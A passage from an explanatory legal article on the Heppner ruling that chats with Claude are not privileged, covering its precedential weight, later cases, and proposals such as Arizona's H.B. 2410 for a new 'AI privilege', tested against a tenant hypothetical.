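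If the Second Circuit ordered a new trial for some other reason, it might rule on the AI Documents to guide the next judge. The witness-advocate problem would be smaller at a second trial, because O'Neil could testify without also being Heppner's lawyer.

Even if the appeals court rules on privilege, its decision might be narrow. The judges could agree that Claude is not an attorney and stop there, as Curl and Kshirsagar think Rakoff should have done. That would leave open whether a privacy policy can make a chat non-confidential, which matters to far more people.

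### How much weight other judges must give it

Rakoff is a federal trial judge, so his opinion does not bind any other judge, even in his own courthouse, and he could depart from it himself in a later case. Another judge there may decline to follow *Heppner*, as Rakoff declined to follow *Shih*. A Second Circuit decision, however, would bind federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

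Other courts do not have to follow *Heppner*, but it can still persuade them. Because it came first, lawyers on both sides of later disputes have had to deal with it. *No Counsel, No Privilege* (Copeland and Lawyer, 2026) calls it a landmark, and the headline of Kansas Reflector's *Does Claude dream of electric gavels?* says that the case "sets an AI precedent." These descriptions fairly reflect the attention the ruling got, but they could mislead a reader about its authority. The Kansas Reflector commentary also quotes a *Harvard Law Review* essay urging future courts to "resist the opinion's categorical tilt."

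*Shealy*, the Massachusetts case about a girlfriend's documents, is the decision that most clearly supports Rakoff's ruling. But it concerned work product, as did *Morgan*, which reached the opposite result.

Courts that have followed Rakoff on attorney-client privilege are harder to find. The most likely candidate is *United States v. Zhuo*, a criminal case in the federal court for the Northern District of New York. In a one-line database entry dated April 2, 2026, Charlotin writes that a lawyer had used AI and that the court "suggested associated legal advice is not covered by privilege." If the court meant that a lawyer's advice loses its privilege because he used AI to prepare it, *Zhuo* would go well beyond *Heppner*, where no lawyer used the chatbot. But a suggestion is usually weaker than a holding, and the entry does not show whether the judge relied on Rakoff. Such short entries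 also call for some caution, because the same database lists Heppner as representing himself, although he had a team from Quinn Emanuel.

Charlotin also classifies the chats in *Jones v. Delta* as not privileged. The plaintiff there had no attorney, so her privilege claim would have failed even without Rakoff's ruling. None of the other American rulings in the database, which runs to May 2026, adopts his reasoning on attorney-client privilege.

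Judges are not necessarily rejecting that part of the opinion, since most of the later disputes were about work product and the question rarely came up. A client who has a lawyer but used Claude on his own might not claim the privilege now, because his lawyer has read *Heppner*. The ruling would then influence people without producing decisions that cite it.

### The claim that using AI destroys privilege

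Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* argues that some commentators overstated the decision when they said, soon after the ruling, that anyone who uses generative AI on a legal matter automatically waives privilege. Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* (2026) likewise reads the hearing transcript and the opinion together as a narrow decision that applied ordinary rules to particular facts.

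Part of the explanation may be that Rakoff's remarks at the hearing came out a week before his written opinion. At the hearing, he said he was not seeing "remotely any basis" for a claim of attorney-client privilege, according to Law360. Debevoise quotes him as saying that Heppner had disclosed the material to an AI with "an express provision that what was submitted was not confidential." Those remarks make it sound as though typing into the tool destroyed the protection. In the written opinion, Rakoff quotes no such provision, treats the chats as never having been privileged, and addresses waiver only in a footnote.

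A landlord who has exchanged twenty emails with her lawyer about evicting a tenant might ask Claude, on a consumer account, how evictions work. Under *Heppner*, that chat is not privileged, but the emails still are because she has not disclosed them. If she pastes one of them into Claude, then on Rakoff's reasoning she has probably waived the privilege in that email, and perhaps in related ones. *Heppner* does not decide whether an email her lawyer drafts to her with an AI tool is privileged.

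According to Debevoise, even the prosecutors' brief suggested that the work-product doctrine might protect what a client generates with AI if "counsel directed the defendant to run the AI searches." Rakoff made a similar remark about the attorney-client privilege.

Law firms have based their advice on these remarks. Venable recommends that clients use enterprise services with enforceable confidentiality terms and keep records of the lawyer's involvement. Debevoise suggests that a client working at a lawyer's request say so in the prompt. That would create the kind of record that Sequa lacked in *Adlman*. But a client could write this even if no lawyer had asked for the work, so a judge would still want to see the lawyer's request.

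## Whether the law should create an AI privilege

Advice to get a lawyer's request before using a chatbot doesn't help someone who has no lawyer. The attorney-client privilege requires an attorney even when a court reads it generously, and many people take legal problems to a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer. Some people have therefore proposed a new privilege that would cover conversations with AI directly.

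An AI privilege would protect a conversation with a chatbot in its own right, as the law protects a conversation with a therapist. Roth and Wexler instead want to apply the existing attorney-client privilege to AI. They note that the Kovel doctrine already protects some of a client's exchanges with non-attorneys if these are "necessary, or at least highly useful" for getting help from a lawyer. A client who used Claude to turn a box of receipts into a timeline for her lawyer might meet this test, while one who only wanted a second opinion on her lawyer's advice often would not. Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner might have failed it too.

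Heppner's lawyers claimed only the existing protections, but the essay by Robbins that Rakoff quoted is about whether to create a new one.

### Who could create one

In Above the Law's *AI Research Can Be Used Against Clients In Court. It Shouldn’t Be* (2026), a practicing lawyer who wants her clients to use AI asks why "we" can't just "speak a privilege into existence." Federal judges more or less can, because under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence they decide claims of privilege by the common law, interpreted in light of "reason and experience," unless the Constitution, a federal statute or a Supreme Court rule provides otherwise.

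The U.S. Supreme Court used this power in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) to recognize a privilege for psychotherapy. Robbins stresses that nearly every state already had such a privilege and that clinicians agreed treatment depends on confidentiality. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the justices had refused to create a privilege for academic peer review, where the evidence of need was weak. According to Roth and Wexler, any federal trial judge could create an AI privilege after concluding that it served interests important enough to outweigh the lost evidence. But the judge could not cite a consensus like the one in *Jaffee*, and an appeals court would probably overturn the ruling.

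Congress could create the privilege by statute. The committees that draft the federal rules could not do it alone, because a rule that creates or changes a privilege takes effect only if Congress approves it. State legislatures and many state judges can create privileges for their own courts, but under Rule 501, federal courts apply state privilege law only to civil claims and defenses that state law governs. A state statute would not have helped Heppner, who faced federal criminal charges. It could help a tenant facing eviction, since eviction cases are usually in state court.

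### The case for a privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the idea to wide attention. In June 2025, he posted that the company had been thinking about the need for "something like 'AI privilege,'" and that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or doctor. That September, he wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that OpenAI was urging policymakers to give AI conversations the same level of protection. He wanted exceptions under which automated systems would look for serious misuse and people might review the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life.

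Altman's premise that people already confide in chatbots is well supported. Escher and colleagues note that people ask chatbots about evictions, debts and medical malpractice. They also report that the number of people filing federal civil cases without a lawyer has risen more than 50% above earlier averages since ChatGPT's release, though the timing alone doesn't show that chatbots caused the increase.

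A second premise is that people hold back if their words might be used against them. Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona legislator and lawyer who sponsored a bill to create an AI privilege, told a House committee that people seeking the best legal or medical help must be able to "lay out all of the applicable facts," including things they may have done wrong (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*).

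This is also the rationale for the attorney-client privilege, but it is hard to reconcile with the first premise. If millions of people already tell chatbots their secrets without a privilege, the lack of one can't be deterring many people. Robbins calls the likely gain in candor speculative. A supporter could plausibly answer that many users don't know their chats can end up in court and will learn this from rulings like *Heppner*, though that is a prediction.

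The argument about access to legal help is stronger. Curl and Kshirsagar report that law firms bill paralegal time at $100 to $200 an hour and forensic accountants charge $300 to $500. A client who pays for ten hours of paralegal time to organize her records spends $1,000 to $2,000 and keeps the privilege, but she may lose it if she does the same work with Claude on a consumer account. Curl and Kshirsagar object that confidentiality then depends on what a client can afford and on terms of service that few people read.

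Many people have no lawyer. Roth and Wexler note that civil litigants have no general constitutional right to one, and that criminal defendants have a right to an appointed lawyer only if they are actually sentenced to jail. Even defendants with a public defender may get little time with their lawyer. In San Francisco, public defenders recently risked jail for contempt rather than take on more cases.

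However, Curl and Kshirsagar are not asking for a new privilege. The clients they describe mostly have lawyers, and a better reading of the existing privilege would help them. The case for a new privilege depends on whether chatbots help people without lawyers. Four attorneys who reviewed transcripts for Escher and colleagues found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. The chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts, and some of their immigration advice could have made migrants more visible to officials trying to deport them. Supporters of a new privilege can reply that the attorney-client privilege also covers bad advice from lawyers, though the client of a bad lawyer can sue for malpractice.

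### OpenAI's interest

OpenAI would gain from a privilege. Customers might trust its product more, and its opponents in lawsuits would find it harder to obtain users' chats the way the copyright plaintiffs did.

OpenAI has also taken a position in court that is hard to reconcile with the confidentiality of a law office. A ChatGPT user sued the company for allegedly disclosing her queries to Meta and Google. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied in August 2026 that she had consented to terms under which users' prompts "may be disclosed to third parties." The two positions don't strictly conflict, because Altman was describing what the law should be and OpenAI's lawyers were describing a contract. But a lawyer who passed a client's questions to Meta would struggle to justify it by citing the client's consent to a standard form.

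It is unclear how hard OpenAI is still pushing for the privilege. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June covers safety, education and energy at some length but does not mention the privilege, though the company says the agenda is not exhaustive.

An AI privilege could be a good idea even though it would benefit OpenAI. The company's interest is mainly a reason to ask what it would owe its users in return, and Altman's statement is rather vague about that.

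### Robbins's objections

Rakoff borrowed from Robbins the objection that Claude, unlike a lawyer, owes its users no fiduciary duties. Robbins adds that an AI company can change its contractual promises of privacy. But a legislature could impose the missing duties. A statute could forbid companies to disclose or exploit their users' legal questions, and let users sue if they did. The company, rather than Claude, would then owe the duty, which makes sense because the company keeps the records.

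Professional discipline would be harder to copy, since an AI company has no law license that a court could suspend. But discipline can't be a requirement for every privilege, because Robbins includes marriage among the privileged relationships, and no board disciplines spouses. Robbins could answer that marriage has a value of its own that chatting with Claude lacks. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a privilege requires professional discipline.

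His most serious objection is the loss of evidence. Roth and Wexler mention a suspect in recent Florida shootings who asked ChatGPT how best to conceal the crime, and they think the police should undoubtedly still be able to get such prompts. An AI privilege could handle this case by copying the crime-fraud exception, which removes protection from conversations that help someone commit or hide a crime. The privilege would still cover someone who simply confessed to a past crime while asking for legal advice about it.

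In *Jaffee*, the justices had an answer to the general problem. Without a privilege, they reasoned, patients would not make many of the damaging admissions in the first place, so courts lose little by protecting them. This answer works less well for chatbots, because people are making the admissions anyway. At least at first, an AI privilege would hide a good deal of evidence that already exists. (Robbins adds that AI outputs can be altered or wholly invented. He counts this against a privilege, but if the records are that unreliable, courts would lose less by excluding them.)

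Robbins also expects the privilege to benefit AI companies more than users. Companies could advertise a "confidential therapist" without improving their safeguards, and use the privilege to withhold records from regulators. A statute could prevent some of this by giving the privilege to the user, as attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, so that a company could not invoke it for its own benefit. It could also exempt regulators' inspections and users' lawsuits against the company from the privilege. It could not stop companies from using the privilege in their marketing, although Robbins suggests treating false claims of confidentiality as a deceptive practice.

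Another difficult objection is that an AI privilege would protect a man's account of his troubles from prosecutors if he typed it into Claude but not if he wrote it in a diary. Supporters could reply that he was asking Claude for advice, which a diary can't give. But a well-informed friend can give advice too, and that conversation isn't privileged. To justify protecting the conversation with Claude but not the one with the friend, supporters have to rely on the argument about people who have nobody qualified to ask.

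### Arizona's one-sentence bill

Arizona came closest to enacting such a privilege in 2026. The Arizona House of Representatives' one-sentence *House Bill 2410* (2026) would make a person's communication with an AI privileged if she "would have been entitled to privileged communication" when seeking the same advice from a human professional. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026) lists the relevant existing privileges, which cover communications with lawyers, doctors, clergy and behavioral health professionals.

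The House passed the bill by 53 votes to 4 on February 23, six days after Rakoff issued his opinion. According to BillTrack50 (2026), its sponsors included Republicans and a Democrat. The Senate Judiciary Committee held it without a vote on March 11, and the bill had died by June 14.

The bill left much to judges. It did not define artificial intelligence, so they would have had to decide whether it covered a search engine that writes summaries. It also did not address privacy policies. A judge might have treated the chat as a private conversation with a lawyer and found it privileged, or reasoned like Rakoff that nobody has a privilege in what she tells a company that may disclose it. Kolodin apparently intended some of this, since he told the committee that a part-time legislature was badly placed to regulate a fast-changing technology and that the bill would let courts develop the law.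 That is a reasonable way to start a privilege, but a tenant deciding what to type would not know whether it protected her.

### Four designs tested on Heppner and a tenant

Suppose a tenant receives an eviction notice after missing two months' rent. She has no lawyer, so she asks a chatbot what to do. She tells it that she stopped paying when the heating failed, but also that she had lost her job and that her cousin has moved in, which her lease forbids. Her landlord later demands the chat.

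The tenant already has some protection. Her claim of attorney-client privilege would fail, but a court that followed *Warner* would probably treat the chat as work product because she was preparing for an eviction case. The landlord might overcome that protection by showing substantial need. If she had asked the chatbot months earlier whether she could withhold rent, before she expected a lawsuit, that chat would probably have no protection. A new privilege would cover the earlier chat, but it would still help her less than the access argument suggests. Under any version of the privilege, the landlord could still ask her in court whether her cousin lives there.

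The table assumes that each design applied in the court concerned.

| Design | Heppner's AI Documents | The tenant's chat |
|---|---|---|
| Full privilege, matching every human profession that has one | Privileged | Privileged |
| Privilege for legal advice only | Probably privileged | Privileged |
| Privilege only for services that accept duties of confidentiality | Not privileged, unless Anthropic had accepted them | Depends on the service |
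| Limits on retention and disclosure, with no privilege | Available to prosecutors | The company may have deleted it, but she may still have a copy |

A full privilege fits Altman's comparison with doctors and lawyers. It would also give Heppner everything he asked for. The access argument can't justify that result, because he had lawyers from Quinn Emanuel and could have discussed his defense with them in confidence.

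A privilege for legal advice alone would hide less evidence than a broader one, but it would leave out the medical and personal conversations that Altman thinks are so sensitive. It would also protect advice that most states don't allow a non-lawyer to give, according to Escher and colleagues. A New York Senate bill would make companies liable when their chatbots give advice reserved for licensed professionals such as lawyers, according to Keckley (2026), in *NY Bill Would Expand Liability For Chatbot Operators*. A state could sensibly adopt both this liability and a privilege, because the company would bear the liability and the user would hold the privilege. Courts already protect a client who confides in a fake lawyer without approving of the fake lawyer's conduct.

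The third design meets more of Robbins's objections than the others. To qualify, a service might have to delete chats after a short period, train on sensitive ones only if the user opted in, and submit to independent audits. Robbins proposes these safeguards as an alternative to a privilege, but they could equally be conditions for one. The danger is that only expensive services would accept them, as Dominguez Braswell feared about the AI clause in her protective order. The tenant, using a free chatbot, would then have no privilege, while a company's executives would have one. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring any company that offers a qualifying service to offer a free version on the same terms.

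Robbins prefers the fourth design, in which companies keep less data and judges control access to it. Legislators seem to prefer it too. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills. Its categories of provisions include data protection but not evidentiary privilege. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists proposals in Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont to restrict training on data, and in Florida, New York and Utah to limit data sharing. In Congress, the People-First Chatbot Act would protect users from "exploitative data practices," according to the privacy group EPIC, which supports it.

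Encryption could give users similar protection without a statute, because a company that can't read its stored chats can't give an opponent a readable copy. In August 2025, Altman said OpenAI was seriously considering encryption, probably starting with temporary chats, but he gave no date, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025).

None of this would have helped Heppner, because the FBI found his documents at home. It might help the tenant only a little, because an opponent can seek chats from the user, the provider or both, as the International Center for Law & Economics points out. She also generally has a duty not to delete relevant evidence once she expects a lawsuit. The fourth design would protect her better if it also covered her own copies and required the landlord to show a judge why he needed them. She would then have roughly the qualified protection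 of work product, extended to the months before she expected a lawsuit. For her, that may be nearly as useful as a privilege, and courts would lose less evidence.

### Guidance from bar associations

Bar associations cannot create a privilege, but they can tell lawyers how to protect the existing one. The New York City Bar Association says that much depends on the facts of each case and how they measure up against long-standing common-law principles. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 477R allows lawyers to send client information electronically if they take reasonable precautions, and its Formal Opinion 512 extends that approach to generative AI. Curl and Kshirsagar point out that both opinions regulate what lawyers do, whereas in *Heppner* the client used the chatbot.

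They want new guidance on whether and how lawyers can direct clients to use AI without losing the privilege, and they want lawyers to have a duty to advise clients about it. A lawyer could then raise the subject at the first meeting, before the client had typed anything into a chatbot. That might have changed what Heppner did, since he had lawyers while he was using Claude, but it would not help the tenant.
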